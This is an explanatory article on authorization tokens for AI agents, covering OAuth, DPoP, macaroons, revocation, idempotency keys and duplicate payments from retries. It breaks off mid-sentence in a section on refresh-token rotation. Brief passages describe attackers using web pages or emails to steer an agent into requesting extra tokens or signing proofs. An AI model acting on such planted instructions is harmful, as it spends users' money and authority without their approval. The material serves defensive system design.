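# Revocation and replay of authorization tokens held by AI agents

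## Tokens, issuers and agents that try again

An authorization token is data that a service accepts as proof that its holder may do something, such as read a mailbox, merge a code change or move money out of an account. An AI agent here is a program that uses a language model to choose its own steps towards a goal and carries them out by calling other software. Agents depend on tokens because a call that touches someone's account needs proof that the account's owner allowed it.

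Much of the difficulty in this field comes from the difference between a token and the permission it represents. A user who approves a payment has permitted only that one payment, even if the software creates several tokens while making it.

### From approval to use

Four parties take part. The *user* owns the account and gives permission. The *agent* acts for the user. The *issuer* creates tokens after checking that the user granted the authority the agent requests. The *executing service*, such as a bank or a code host, carries out the action. Some papers call it the sink.

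OAuth, a widely used standard for giving software limited access to an account, has the same four parties under different names. *RFC 6750* (Jones and Hardt, 2012) describes how an agent can get this access without needing the user's password. The agent asks the user for permission and receives a grant. It exchanges the grant with the issuer for an access token, which represents how much the user allowed and for how long. It then presents the token to the executing service, which checks that the token is valid before serving the request.

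Jones and Hardt's document covers *bearer tokens*, which, like cloakroom tickets, work for whoever presents them. The holder doesn't have to prove anything else, such as possession of a secret cryptographic key.

An issuer can build a bearer token in two ways. It can write the limits into the token and sign the result, so that the executing service can detect any alteration. Or it can hand out an unguessable string and keep the details on its own machines, so that the service may have to ask the issuer what the string stands for. The choice affects what anyone can change later. If a bank reads everything it needs from a signed token, nothing prompts it to check whether the user has changed her mind since the token was issued.

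Operating-system researchers have an older and stricter idea, the *capability*, which is an unforgeable reference that names an object and carries the right to use it. Any program can write down a file's path, so the operating system has to check whether the program is allowed to open the file. It then gives the program a handle, which is itself the permission to read or write that file, depending on how the file was opened. The operating system protects the table behind the handle. A bearer token has no such protection because it is only data, so any program that can read it can copy it.

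Zhou and Zhang (2026) distinguish grants from approvals in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, a survey of the recent literature. A *grant* gives an agent part of the user's authority for a task, under stated conditions. An *approval* is an explicit confirmation that permits one sensitive operation or enlarges the grant. For a payment, the approval is what matters. The *confirmation event* is the recorded moment when the user gave the approval, and its *budget* is the number of times the agent may carry out the action, which is one for most payments.

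### Passing authority on, taking it back, issuing it again

*Delegation* means passing some or all of one's authority to another agent or program. *Attenuation* means narrowing that authority when passing it on. For example, an agent that may pay any supplier up to $5,000 might give a helper a token that allows it to pay one supplier up to $200. Cryptography can stop the helper from widening the token's limits, but it can't by itself keep a running total across several tokens. Zhou and Zhang describe an agent with permission to buy one item that delegates to two purchasing agents and allows each to buy one. Both stay within their own limits, but together they buy two items, which exceeds the original permission.

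*Revocation* is the withdrawal of authority before it expires. Its effect depends on timing. Zhou and Zhang point out that revoking an agent's credential does not cancel a request the agent has already submitted, and that nothing can recall information a recipient already has.

*Token replay* means presenting a token again after it has been used. The usual defense is to make tokens single-use. Somebody keeps a list of used tokens, and the service refuses any token on it.

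In *reissuance*, by contrast, the issuer creates a new token for authority that an earlier token already represented. This is usually harmless and necessary, because tokens expire in the middle of long jobs. Jones and Hardt provide for it. When a service rejects a token as expired, revoked or malformed, it returns an error code, and the agent may then request a new token and try again. An issuer therefore has no reason to treat a request for another token after a failure as suspicious. To tell a harmless reissuance from a harmful one, the issuer needs to know what happened to the authority that the earlier token represented. An issuer's durable record of approvals, tokens, uses and withdrawals is its *issuer state*.

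### The caller who cannot tell

Agents retry requests mostly because they don't know what happened the first time, a problem much older than agents. *Implementing Remote Procedure Calls* (1984) describes a package that Birrell and Nelson built at the Xerox Palo Alto Research Center. A remote procedure call lets a program on one machine run a procedure on another as though it were local. If the call returned, the package guaranteed that the procedure had run exactly once. If the package reported an exception, the procedure had run once or not at all, and in the paper's words "the user is not told which". The user also couldn't tell whether the other machine had crashed or the network had failed.

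Birrell and Nelson set no time limit on a remote call, because local procedure calls have none. The caller waited as long as the remote machine kept answering periodic probes. If a caller does set a limit, its request may still take effect after it has stopped waiting. *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) lists this as one of three possible explanations for a timeout when an agent has asked a service to do something. The other two are that the service never ran the request, and that it ran the request but the response was lost. The agent sees the same timeout in each case. *RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026) notes that trying again completes the task if the request failed before execution, but creates a duplicate if the request ran or is still running.

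Li proves that an agent cannot always avoid a duplicate transfer by reading the account history and resending only if the transfer is missing. If the service never ran the request, an agent that reliably finishes its task must resend it within some time T. Suppose instead that the original request is merely slow and takes longer than T + λ to take effect, where λ is the lag in the account history. Until the agent resends, everything it can read is identical in the two cases, so it also resends in the slow case, and the transfer happens twice. Checking is safe if the agent knows the longest time a request can stay in transit and waits that long, plus the lag, before it reads the history. Li notes that few services document such a bound.

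An *idempotency key* lets a caller safely repeat a request without knowing whether an earlier attempt took effect. The caller attaches the same identifier to the original request and to every repeat. The service acts on each key at most once, and if it receives the key again, it returns the first result. A caller that resends the request with the same key until it gets an answer therefore produces exactly one effect.

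Liu and colleagues count a retry as protected only if the key belongs to the same operation with the same contents and the service still has it on file. Once the service has discarded the key, the retry instead needs authoritative evidence that the original attempt ended without an effect and can't take effect later.

Birrell and Nelson had already used a forerunner of the key. Each call carried an identifier containing the calling machine, the calling process and a sequence number. The receiving machine kept a table of the last sequence number from each process and discarded any call packet whose number was not higher. It could drop an idle entry after, say, five minutes, when no more stray copies were likely. This handled the copies that the communications package itself sent.

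When a program received an exception and made the call again, the new call got a new number, so the numbering did not catch the repeat. *End to end arguments in system design* (2022), a set of reading notes on the systems paper of that name, gives the general reason. When an application repeats a request as part of its own failure handling, the repeat looks like a different message to the communication system, which therefore cannot suppress it, and only the application has the information needed to recognise the duplicate.

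### Why agents repeat themselves

Agents are applications of this kind, and they can repeat a request for more reasons than most. The most obvious are timeouts and lost acknowledgements. Software beneath the agent can also repeat a request without the agent's involvement. A client library may resend a failed request automatically (Li models a common default of up to three retries, with growing pauses), and some message systems deliver the same request twice and report an ordinary success.

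Replanning is more specific to agents. A conventional program retries by sending the same bytes again, whereas an agent that gets an unclear answer may reconsider the problem and try something different. Zhou and Zhang describe agents changing the arguments after a timeout, splitting one request into several, or switching to another tool, after which the repeat no longer carries the original's identifier. Software that compares identifiers would then fail to detect that it was the same payment, although a person reading the logs would recognize it.

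Dividing work among agents can also lead to repeated actions. Parallel workers can each find the same job undone and start on it. A parent agent that hands a payment to a helper and hears nothing back may make the payment itself, while the helper carries on with a plan the parent has since dropped. An agent that crashes and resumes from a saved state (a checkpoint restore) may have no record of a payment it made after the save, and may pay again. None of this requires a bug in the ordinary sense, since a useful assistant should try again when something seems to have failed. *Beyond Single-Use Tokens* (Xu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) reports tests in which agents facing an unclear outcome proposed an equivalent action again about four times in ten.

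### One approval, two transfers

Xu and colleagues also give an example of where this leads. A user confirms a single transfer of $500. The issuer creates a single-use token, z1, and the agent presents it to the bank. The bank makes the transfer, but its reply never reaches the agent. The agent has no evidence that the payment went through, so it asks the issuer for authority to make it. The issuer's only record is a list of spent tokens. The request is valid and comes from the right agent, so the issuer creates a new token, z2.

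| Event | Tokens marked as spent | Total paid out |
|---|---|---|
| User approves one transfer of $500 | none | $0 |
| Issuer creates z1 | none | $0 |
| Bank accepts z1 and pays; the reply gets lost | z1 | $500 |
| Agent asks again; issuer creates z2 | z1 | $500 |
| Bank accepts z2 and pays | z1, z2 | $1,000 |

The agent used each token once, and the bank would have refused z1 a second time. The single-use rule worked as intended, but $1,000 still left the account on an approval for $500. Xu and colleagues call this *semantic replay*, in which an agent carries out an approved action more times than the user approved, even though every token is new.

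An idempotency key could have prevented the second payment if the second request had carried the same key as the first and the bank still had that key on file. The example assumes that the second request had a different key because the agent had replanned, restarted or made up a new one. Since the key and the token were both new, the bank treated the request as a new payment.

The issuer also can't refuse every request that resembles an earlier one, because people sometimes owe the same landlord $500 twice. The number of times the user confirmed distinguishes a second rent payment from a duplicate of the first, but a list of spent tokens doesn't record it.

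Designers of token systems have usually had theft in mind, which is a different problem from this one. Jones and Hardt define token replay as something an attacker attempts, and they list it beside forgery and the disclosure of a token's contents. Encrypting the connection keeps a thief from reading the token, a signature exposes tampering, and single use limits the use a thief can make of a stolen copy. In the $500 example, the money would leave even with all these defences in place, because z2 is genuine and reaches the bank from the agent that was meant to have it. An attacker can still exploit this weakness without stealing a token. Xu and colleagues allow for an attacker who controls web pages or emails that the agent reads and uses them to make it request another token.

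### Where the controlling record could sit

Some part of the system has to store the information that would have stopped the second transfer. There are five main views about where to store it, and real systems often combine them. Most of the work applying these views to AI agents appears in preprints from 2026, whose authors tested their own designs.

- **In the token.** The issuer writes the limits into the token itself, so that any service can enforce them without asking anyone and any holder can narrow them before passing the token on.
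- **In a register.** The executing service looks up whether the authority still stands before it acts, so that a user who withdraws it can expect the withdrawal to count.
- **In a ledger of approvals.** The issuer keeps a durable count of how often each approval has led to an action, whatever tokens it has created along the way, which is the position Xu and colleagues defend.
- **At the executing service.** The bank or code host makes the final decision at the *commit point*, the last moment at which it can still refuse to make the effect durable.
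- **With a custodian.** The agent never holds a reusable credential at all, and a separate custodian keeps it, checks the user's approval and carries out the matching operation itself.

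## The view that limits belong in the token

When a token contains the user's limits, a service can decide on a request without contacting another system. It checks the signature with a key and the expiry time with a clock, both on its own machine.

Speed is the easiest advantage to measure. Prakash (2026) timed the check of a signed token in *AIP*, a protocol for agents that pass work to one another, at 0.049 milliseconds in Rust and 0.189 in Python. With agents running on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash model, the whole protocol added 2.35 milliseconds, or 0.086% of the total time. But if the language model takes up nearly all the time, a call to the issuer wouldn't slow the agent much either. In *CAPMAS*, Veski, Guerraoui and Froelicher (2026) ran a complete request through a small group of agents ten times and found that it took 10.8 seconds on average, including about 10 seconds for the language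 model. They expect authorization calls to matter more as models get faster and groups of agents grow, which is plausible, but they didn't test it.

Availability is a better argument. If a bank has to ask the issuer about every payment, no agent can pay anyone while the issuer is down. A bank that checks tokens locally can keep processing payments during the outage.

Privacy is another argument for putting limits in the token. If services must check every token with its issuer, the issuer learns where the agent goes and when. *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (Subramanian and Sengupta, 2026) describes a group of agents that book a holiday. The traveller's software shows the airline and the hotel different identities so that they can't link the two bookings, but a central lookup service might be able to link them. However, a token that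 carries its own limits may also carry a lot of other information. The tokens that Veski and colleagues use include, in plain text, the user's original question and each agent's instructions to the next.

Local checking probably helps most when agents work across organisations. Prakash points out that every organisation using OAuth needs its own issuer, and that outsiders can't check its tokens without a prior arrangement. If the issuer signs tokens with a private key and publishes the matching public key, any service that has reason to trust that key can check the signature.

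### Expiry and audience

The usual format for a signed token is the JSON Web Token (JWT), a block of named fields followed by the issuer's signature. The `exp` field sets when the token expires. This limits how long an unwanted permission can last, although an agent can do a lot in a few minutes. The `aud` field names the audience, which is the service the issuer made the token for. Without it, a dishonest shop that receives a token from an agent could present the same token to the agent's bank. Fett, Campbell and colleagues (2023) report in *OAuth 2.0 Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP)* that audience limits have proved too cumbersome for many deployments.

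Only the issuer can change a signed JWT, which is a nuisance for groups of agents. An agent that wants help with part of a task must either hand over its whole token, which gives the helper more access than it needs, or ask the issuer for a narrower one. OAuth's procedure for the second option, token exchange, requires a network call at every handover.

### Binding a token to a key

A token's expiry and audience fields limit when and where a thief can use it. DPoP, which the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) published as a Proposed Standard in September 2023, is designed to make a stolen token useless on its own.

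The agent creates a pair of keys and keeps the private one. When it asks for a token, the issuer ties the token to the public key. The agent then sends a signed object, the DPoP proof, with every request. The proof contains the request's web address and method (whether it reads or submits data, for example), the time, a unique identifier called `jti`, and a hash (a short fingerprint) of the access token. The service checks the proof's signature against the public key tied to the token. A thief who has copied only the token can't produce that signature.

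The identifier, `jti`, guards against a thief who copies a proof along with the token. The service can remember each `jti` for as long as it would accept the proof, preferably seconds or minutes, and refuse any it has already seen at the same address. Fett and colleagues call this very strong protection when a service enforces it strictly, but concede that it may not be feasible when several servers behind one address share no state.

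The identifier doesn't prevent the duplicate $500 transfer. It belongs to the proof, and the agent must make a new proof for every request. An agent that repeats a payment signs a proof with a new `jti`, and the service accepts that proof even if the access token is the same. The service can't use the proofs to spot that the two payments match, either, because the signature doesn't cover the request body, where the amount and payee would normally be. Fett and colleagues left the body out on purpose to keep DPoP simple, and rely on the encrypted connection to protect it.

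DPoP also relies on whoever signs the proofs to act honestly. Fett and colleagues give the example of a bank employee who signs proofs in advance on a bank computer and copies them to another machine for later use. A service can prevent this by requiring each proof to include a recent, unpredictable value that the service chose. This does not stop hostile code inside the agent from signing fresh proofs while the agent is online. An agent following instructions from a malicious web page could presumably do the same.

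### Macaroons

*Macaroons* (Birgisson, Politz and colleagues, 2014) addresses the narrowing problem with a token that any holder can restrict without asking the issuer. A macaroon consists of an identifier, a list of conditions called *caveats*, and one signature.

The signature comes from HMAC, a function that takes a secret key and a message and produces a short value. Nobody can compute the value without the key, or work back from the value to the key. The trick is to use each value as the key for the next step. Suppose a bank issues a macaroon for payments from an account, and an agent wants a helper to pay one supplier, Acme, no more than $200. The chain looks like this:

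```
s0 = HMAC(K,  id)
s1 = HMAC(s0, "payee = Acme")
s2 = HMAC(s1, "amount <= $200")
```

K is a root key that only the bank knows, and `id` is a random string that the bank uses to look up K. The bank gives the agent `id` and s0. The agent computes s1 and s2 on its own machine, then passes `id`, the two caveats and s2 to the helper, but not s0 or s1.

When the helper presents the macaroon, the bank starts from K and repeats the three steps. If the result is s2, nobody has tampered with the list, and the bank tests each caveat against the request. The helper can't remove the $200 limit, because the signature without it is s1, which the helper can't recover from s2. It can't raise the limit to $2,000 for the same reason. It can add a third caveat, since that requires only s2, but adding "amount <= $900" wouldn't raise the limit because every caveat has to hold.

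However, the bank tests the caveats against one request at a time, so a helper that presents the macaroon ten times can move $2,000 without breaking any condition.

The bank can check both of these caveats by itself. A *third-party caveat* requires evidence from someone else, and works as follows:

1. The agent picks a fresh secret key, r, and puts two encrypted copies of it in the caveat. The third party can open one copy, which also contains the condition to check. The other is encrypted with the macaroon's current signature, which the bank can recompute.
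2. The holder sends the third party its copy. If the condition holds, the third party returns a *discharge*, a second macaroon whose chain starts from r.
3. The holder ties the discharge to the main macaroon and sends both to the bank.
4. The bank recovers r from its own copy and checks the discharge. It never contacts the third party.

Birgisson and colleagues propose using third-party caveats for revocation. The third party is a service that tracks whether the authority still stands and issues discharges that last for minutes or seconds. Once the user withdraws the authority, the service stops issuing discharges, and the macaroon stops working when the last one expires. A single discharge can cover hundreds of macaroons that share the caveat. The added delay can be small. In a test where a browser window on the user's own machine issued the discharges, each image took about 3 milliseconds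 longer to fetch. This approach moves the lookup from the bank to the agent. If the revocation service goes down, the agent can't use the macaroon after its current discharge expires.

The bank can also keep a separate root key for each macaroon in a database. Deleting a key revokes its macaroon and every macaroon derived from it. But the bank must then maintain the database across all its servers, and the token was supposed to make that kind of central record unnecessary.

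Macaroons have a more serious weakness when several organisations are involved. A service needs K to check a macaroon, and anyone with K can create any macaroon. Birgisson and colleagues accept that only the service that created a macaroon can verify it. Newer formats such as Biscuit avoid this by using public-key signatures. *Vouchsafe* (2026), a proposal for checking identity and trust offline, describes Biscuit as a sequence of signed blocks, with conditions written in a small logic language that a verifier can evaluate locally.

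Public-key signatures looked slow in 2014, when Birgisson and colleagues measured 2.8 microseconds for an HMAC, 458 for a signature with RSA, then a common public-key method, and 54,000 for generating an RSA key pair. Prakash, who builds on Biscuit, verifies a token that has been delegated five times in under a millisecond, and each delegation adds 340 to 380 bytes. For most agents, speed no longer seems a good reason to prefer HMAC. In a slide deck on macaroons, Madden (2024) lists their lack of a formal standard among the reasons not to use them, although he notes that they can take ordinary JWT fields such as `aud` and `exp` as caveats.

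### Narrowing a token for a sub-agent

Veski and colleagues built an agent system on macaroons. In their example, a user asks for the salary of the person who leads Project Phoenix. The issuer creates a macaroon that allows access to project and staff records. A coordinating agent copies it, adds a caveat that limits access to the project records, and gives the copy to a second agent, which finds that Sara leads the project. The coordinator then derives a different copy from its own, broader macaroon for the agent that looks up salaries, and the issuer plays no part in either handover.

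Each agent has to list the permissions it is passing on, and the final request must fall within every list in the chain. If an agent forgets to add its list, the system refuses the request, whereas a system built on prohibitions would have allowed too much. Adding a caveat took 0.01 milliseconds on a single machine, compared with 0.30 milliseconds for token exchange.

However, the project service in this system has to ask the issuer to check the macaroon before it does anything, because only the issuer has the root key. Veski and colleagues present this as an advantage, since the issuer can revoke a token instantly by invalidating its request identifier. They have shown that agents can narrow tokens without the issuer, but every action in their system still has to wait for the issuer's answer.

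In *AgentCap* (2026), a public-key design, each agent signs its own link in the chain, and the verifier checks every signature back to the root. The verifier must also check each link for revocation, and may not rely on an earlier check that found the chain valid.

The narrowing itself looks sound. Prakash attacked his protocol 600 times, sometimes by passing a token on more times than the user allowed, and it rejected every attempt.

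### Two proposals for agents

Subramanian and Sengupta, of Accenture Labs, present their proposal in a preprint that reports no tests. In their example, a user who wants a holiday in Paris gives a coordinating agent, Atlas, a signed token with a budget of $5,000. Atlas gives a flight agent, Skyway, a token that lets it hold seats costing up to $1,500, and gives similar tokens to agents for hotels, restaurants and local transport. Each service checks that every token in the chain is narrower than the one before. A separate program, the wallet, keeps the private keys, so malicious text cannot trick the language model into revealing them.

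This plan depends heavily on revocation. At first the agents may only hold seats and rooms. When the user approves the whole trip, Atlas revokes those tokens and issues new ones that allow the agents to spend money. If the user changes the plan instead, Atlas revokes the tokens and starts again, and the user can stop everything by revoking Atlas's own token. Yet Subramanian and Sengupta write that revocation is "extremely hard or even impossible" if services check tokens purely offline. For most cases they accept an online service that can confirm whether a token is still valid, and the delay that comes with it. They also suggest three ways to avoid depending on a central service:

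- **Short lives.** Tokens last about five minutes, and agents have to renew them. A revoked token fails at its next renewal.
- **Walking the chain.** Each token refers to its parent, and the service checks every ancestor. Revoking one token then cuts off everything below it, but deep chains take longer to check.
- **An accumulator.** This is a single published cryptographic value that stands for all the valid tokens. Each token carries evidence that it belongs to the set, and the evidence fails once the issuer has removed the token. The authors admit that the cryptography is complex to manage.

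All three still need something fresh from outside the token, whether a renewal, an answer about a parent or the latest published value. An online validity check would also reveal to its operator when services receive tokens, which would reduce the intended privacy.

*Transaction-Bound Authorization Tokens for Software and AI Agents (SPT-Txn)* (Coetzee, 2026) stays closer to the offline ideal. It is an Internet-Draft, a working paper that lapses after six months unless its author renews it. Coetzee submitted the July 2026 version to the IETF's OAuth working group as an individual, so the group has not adopted it. Its intended status is Experimental.

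SPT-Txn has three kinds of token. A root token sets the most that an agent may do, delegated tokens narrow that limit, and a transaction token permits one declared action and should expire within seconds. A child token can't expire later than its parent, and it contains a hash of the parent's exact bytes, so nobody can attach it to a more permissive parent. If an agent leaves a spending limit out of a child token, the parent's limit still applies.

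The transaction token also contains a hash of the declared action's tool, parameters and target. The verifier hashes the actual request in the same way and refuses it if the two hashes differ. Both sides must first put the request into the same standard form, and Coetzee ranks a mismatch in that form as the most likely serious risk, since it would bypass authorization completely. The hash check protects well against an agent that has a token for one action and tries another. It doesn't distinguish this month's rent from a duplicate payment, because two identical transfers to the same landlord produce the same hash.

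For revocation, the verifier keeps a copy of a signed list of token statuses and refuses any token marked as revoked. It must not fetch the list while a request is waiting, so it can miss revocations made since its copy was issued. If the copy is missing or has expired, the verifier must refuse the request. Coetzee treats replay similarly. The verifier enforces single use with a cache of tokens it has seen, and refuses all requests if the cache is unavailable. An SPT-Txn verifier can therefore keep accepting tokens during a short failure of the issuer, but not if it loses its status list or token cache.

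### Why single use needs shared memory

A signature proves only that the issuer granted some authority at the time of signing. It can't reflect the user's later decisions or what the agent has since done with the token.

The check on a signed token depends only on the token, the key, the request and the time. Suppose a token expires at 10:05 and an agent presents it for the same payment at 10:00 and again at 10:01. Only the time differs, and both times are before the expiry, so if the token passes the check at 10:00, it also passes at 10:01. Writing "single use" in the token doesn't prevent this, because the token is the same after the first use. To recognize the second request as a repeat, the bank needs a record that it has already made the payment.

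The bank must keep its record of a used token's identifier for at least as long as it would accept the token, which is one good reason for short expiry times. It must also look up the identifier and record it in one indivisible step. Otherwise, if two copies of a request arrive together, the bank can find the identifier missing both times and pay twice.

Suppose the bank has two servers, A and B, and each keeps its own list. Both trust the same issuer and check signatures correctly.

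| Event | A's list | B's list | Total paid out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent presents token 17 to A; A pays $500 | 17 | empty | $500 |
| Agent presents token 17 to B; B pays $500 | 17 | 17 | $1,000 |

If ten servers keep separate lists of used tokens, an agent could use a single-use token ten times, once on each server. Copying entries between the servers every few seconds shortens the time in which the agent can reuse the token but doesn't eliminate it. Fett and colleagues describe the same problem for authorization codes, the supposedly one-time codes that an agent exchanges for its first token. When the issuer runs on several replicas, some may not yet have a record that an agent has used a code.

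The bank could give A and B a single shared list, but a server that loses its connection to the list must either refuse payments or risk duplicates. The bank could also route every request with a given token to the same server. That server's list is then complete for the token, but no other server can safely take over without that list. Naming an audience in the token at least keeps the problem inside one organisation, since a hotel that refuses the bank's tokens doesn't need the bank's list.

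The availability argument holds for actions that are harmless to repeat, such as reading a calendar. It mostly fails for payments, because a bank that wants each token to work only once has to check a record before it acts, and may have to stop if it can't reach that record.

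## The view that authority must be looked up and withdrawable

A token that contains its own limits is easy to issue but hard to revoke. People who want tokens checked against a register accept the extra lookup so that a user can revoke a token after it has been issued. Operating-system designers had much the same argument about capabilities in the 1970s.

### Taking back a capability

Redell's doctoral thesis, *Naming and Protection in Extendible Operating Systems* (1974), uses two programs to describe the problem. Program A gives program B a capability for a file, and B can copy it and pass it on. If A later trusts B less, it can send B a weaker capability. But B still has the first one, so A has to assume that B can use both, which means A can never take a privilege back with simple copying.

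Redell found a flaw in each obvious remedy. A could search B's memory and weaken every copy, but B might move copies during the search or have already passed some to programs outside A's control. The system could forbid copying, but then B couldn't pass the capability to another program as part of a call. The file's owner could change the file's internal identifier, but that would invalidate every capability for the file, including those held by programs the owner still trusted.

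Some researchers concluded that capability systems couldn't support revocation. In *Capability Myths Demolished*, Miller, Yee and Shapiro (2003) call this belief the Irrevocability Myth and quote a paper that calls revocation "infeasible". They answer it with a technique they credit to Redell, which uses a pair of small forwarding objects.

Suppose Alice wants to give Bob access to Carol that she can later withdraw. She creates a forwarder, F, and a switch, R. She gives F to Bob and keeps R. Whatever Bob sends to F goes through R to Carol. When Alice turns R off, R drops its pointer to Carol, and messages sent to F no longer reach her. If Bob has passed F to Ted, Ted loses access too, because Bob never had a direct reference to Carol to pass on.

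Miller and colleagues concede that Alice hasn't literally revoked a capability, since Bob still holds F. But she has ended the access that F provided, which is what she wanted. *Paradigm Regained*, by Miller and Shapiro, traces the supposed proofs of impossibility to the assumption that access can be controlled only by rearranging who holds which references. Alice leaves Bob's reference alone and changes what happens when he uses it.

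Redell extended the idea to chains of delegation. Each program that passes on a capability adds a link, a small piece of memory that contains the next capability in the chain. The system follows the chain on every use and allows only what every link allows. If A lends a file to B and B lends it to D, B can cut off D, and A can cut off both. If D also received access from C, D keeps that access.

Every use has to follow the whole chain, which is slow. A program could also build a circular chain by accident and send the system into an endless loop. Redell therefore wanted revocation built into the lowest layer of the operating system. Miller and colleagues report that two later systems, KeyKOS and EROS, cached the result of following a chain, which addresses the speed problem.

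### What has to change

In the forwarding schemes, B's copy of the capability stays the same, so revoking it means changing something else that the request depends on, such as R's pointer or the contents of a link. Revocation therefore needs changeable state on the path between the holder and the resource, and every request has to depend on that state. An expiry time is the weakest version of this, because only the clock changes and the user can't make the expiry come sooner.

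Redell notes that a program placed between the holder and the object, such as a forwarder, can enforce any access rule its author chooses. Alice could, for example, build a forwarder that closes after one message. But suppose Bob's message gets through, the reply is lost, and Alice gives him a second forwarder so that he can try again. Carol may then receive the same instruction twice, as in the $500 problem, even though each forwarder worked only once.

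Miller and colleagues also explain that the myth is true if capabilities are like door keys, because nobody can take back keys that people can copy and give to anyone. Signed tokens are much closer to door keys than to references that an operating system protects. Miller and colleagues put SPKI, an early format for signed authorization certificates, in this class. They had not heard of anyone building forwarders for such certificates, though it was possible in principle. OAuth instead lets the issuer revoke tokens.

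### Revocation in OAuth

An agent that uses OAuth often holds two tokens. It presents the *access token* to the executing service. The *refresh token* usually lasts longer and goes only to the issuer, which returns a new access token. This lets the agent work for hours without interrupting the user each time an access token expires.

*OAuth 2.0 Token Revocation* (Lodderstedt, Dronia and Scurtescu, 2013), also known as RFC 7009, defines an address at the issuer where an agent can cancel a token it no longer needs, for example, because the user has logged out. The issuer first checks that the token belongs to the agent that sent it, so one agent can't cancel another's token this way. Users can separately withdraw the whole grant.

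Cancelling one token may or may not cancel its relatives:

| Token that the agent cancels | What happens to related tokens |
|---|---|
| Refresh token, where the issuer can revoke access tokens | The issuer should also cancel every access token from the same grant |
| Refresh token, where the issuer can't revoke access tokens | Existing access tokens keep working until they expire |
| Access token | The issuer may also cancel the refresh token, but doesn't have to |

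The last row matters for an agent that has misbehaved, because if someone cancels only its access token, the agent may be able to use the refresh token to get another.

Issuers make different choices within these rules. According to Ping Identity's */oauth2/token/revoke* documentation, revoking a refresh token revokes all tokens from the same grant, but if a user has several grants, each must be revoked separately. The *Revoke Token* page of Resend, an email service, describes the same effect on a grant's tokens, but Resend offers no way to revoke a single access token. A developer who wants an emergency stop has to read each issuer's documentation.

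An agent that gets no reply to a revocation request can safely send it again. The issuer reports success even if the token is already invalid, because the purpose of the request has been achieved.

### Asking the issuer, or reading its list

Cancelling a token at the issuer has no effect if the bank never checks with the issuer. If the token is just an unguessable string, the bank has to check, and the issuer can reject the token. For signed tokens, Lodderstedt and colleagues note that immediate revocation needs further communication between the issuer and the bank, which had no standard form in 2013.

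*Introspection*, which the IETF standardized two years later as RFC 7662, supplies one. The bank sends the token to the issuer and receives a short record. The only required field is `active`, which is true or false. The record can also include the token's scope, expiry time and user. The issuer answers false if the token has expired or the user has revoked it, and it should not tell the bank the reason.

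Checking with the issuer lets the user withdraw the agent's authority. It also makes the bank depend on the issuer, which people who put limits in the token want to avoid. A bank can reuse a recent answer to save time, but it will then be slower to learn of a revocation.

Introspection wouldn't have stopped the second $500 transfer. If the bank had asked about z2, the issuer would have returned `active: true`, since nobody had cancelled it.

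A *status list* avoids a call for every token. In the Token Status List, a design from the IETF's OAuth working group, the issuer gives each token a position in a long string of bits, then signs and publishes the string. The bank downloads it and looks up the token's position. At one bit per token, the statuses of a million tokens fit into 125 kilobytes before compression. The bank can keep using its copy during a short outage, and the issuer sees only that the bank fetched the list, not which token it was checking. Coetzee's SPT-Txn relies on such a signed list.

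Subramanian and Sengupta also propose that the user's wallet check a status list before it signs any presentation of a credential to a service. This might stop an honest wallet from using a withdrawn credential, but a service that doesn't trust the wallet would still have to check the credential's status itself.

### When someone uses a code twice

One part of OAuth, the authorization code, does connect a user's consent to the tokens that follow. After the user agrees to give an agent access, the issuer sends this short-lived code back through the user's browser, and the agent exchanges it for its first tokens.

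OAuth's core standard, RFC 6749, allows each authorization code to be used only once. If someone presents a code again, the issuer must refuse the request and should, where possible, revoke every token already issued from that code. A second use suggests that somebody has copied the code, and the issuer can't tell whether the thief or the agent used it first, so the thief may hold the earlier tokens.

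To do this, the issuer has to record which tokens came from which code, which a plain list of used codes doesn't show. This is probably as close as ordinary OAuth comes to keeping a record of an approval, but the record covers only tokens. Cancelling the first caller's access token doesn't reverse a payment the caller has already made.

An honest agent can also trigger the rule. Suppose it sends the code and the issuer creates the tokens, but the reply never arrives, so the agent sends the code again. The issuer refuses it and may cancel the tokens the agent never received. The user then has to consent again, which is a small nuisance for calendar access.

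### Exchanging one token for another

Token exchange, RFC 8693, lets an agent trade a token for a different one, usually narrower or meant for another service. The agent sends the issuer a *subject token*, which represents the user, and can add an *actor token*, which represents whoever will do the work. The new token can name both. If Maria's planning agent brings in a helper to make a payment, the helper's token might contain:

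```
{
  "sub": "maria",
  "aud": "bank.example",
  "act": {
    "sub": "payment-helper",
    "act": { "sub": "planner" }
  }
}
```

The `sub` field at the top names the user. The outer `act` field names the current actor, and the inner one names the agent that acted before it. When the bank decides whether to allow the payment, it should consider Maria and the payment helper, but not the planner, which is named only for the record.

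An issuer can also leave out the `act` claim. RFC 8693 calls this impersonation, because the bank then can't tell the helper from Maria. It can't refuse the helper without also refusing Maria, and its logs won't show which of them made the payment.

The new token doesn't depend on the old one the way F depends on R. Under RFC 8693, the exchange is a single event that creates no tight link between the two tokens. Suppose the planner exchanges its token, T1, for T2 at 10:00, and T2 expires at 11:00. If Maria revokes T1 at 10:05, the helper may be able to keep using T2 for another 55 minutes. An issuer may choose to pass the revocation on, but the standard leaves that to each deployment. Passing it on is harder still if a different organisation issued T2, since that organisation may never hear about T1 again.

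Redell's links don't have this problem because every use of a delegated capability goes back through the earlier links. Token exchange omits this step so the bank can accept T2 without checking T1.

### A lost reply during rotation

Refresh tokens are valuable to thieves because they last a long time. *Rotation* limits the damage by making each one single-use. When an agent presents refresh token R1, the issuer retires it and returns a new refresh token, R2, along with a new access token. The issuer records that R1 and R2 belong to the same *family*, which is all the refresh tokens that descend from one grant.

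If somebody presents R1 again, the issuer knows that something is wrong. A thief may have stolen R1 and used it before or after the real agent did. In either case, the safe response is to cancel the whole family of tokens and make the user log in again.

A lost reply looks the same to the issuer:

| Event | Issuer's record | Agent's refresh token |
|---|---|---|
| The agent is ready to refresh | R1 is current | R1 |
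| The agent presents R1; the issuer sends R2, but the reply gets lost | R1 is retired; R2 is current | R1 |
| The agent presents R1 again | R1 reused; the issuer cancels the family | R1, now useless |

Nobody stole anything, and the agent responded reasonably to the timeout. The issuer's records correctly showed that it had retired R1 and created R2, but it could not determine whether R2 had arrived.

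The usual remedy is a *grace period*. For perhaps 30 seconds after retiring R1, the issuer still accepts it and treats the second request as a retry. If the first reply was lost, the agent gets a working token and the user notices nothing. An agent that stays offline longer than the grace period still has to ask the user to log in.

A thief gets the same 30 seconds. If he has copied R1 and presents it soon after the agent does, the issuer takes him for the agent and sends him tokens. What happens next depends on how the issuer handles the retry:

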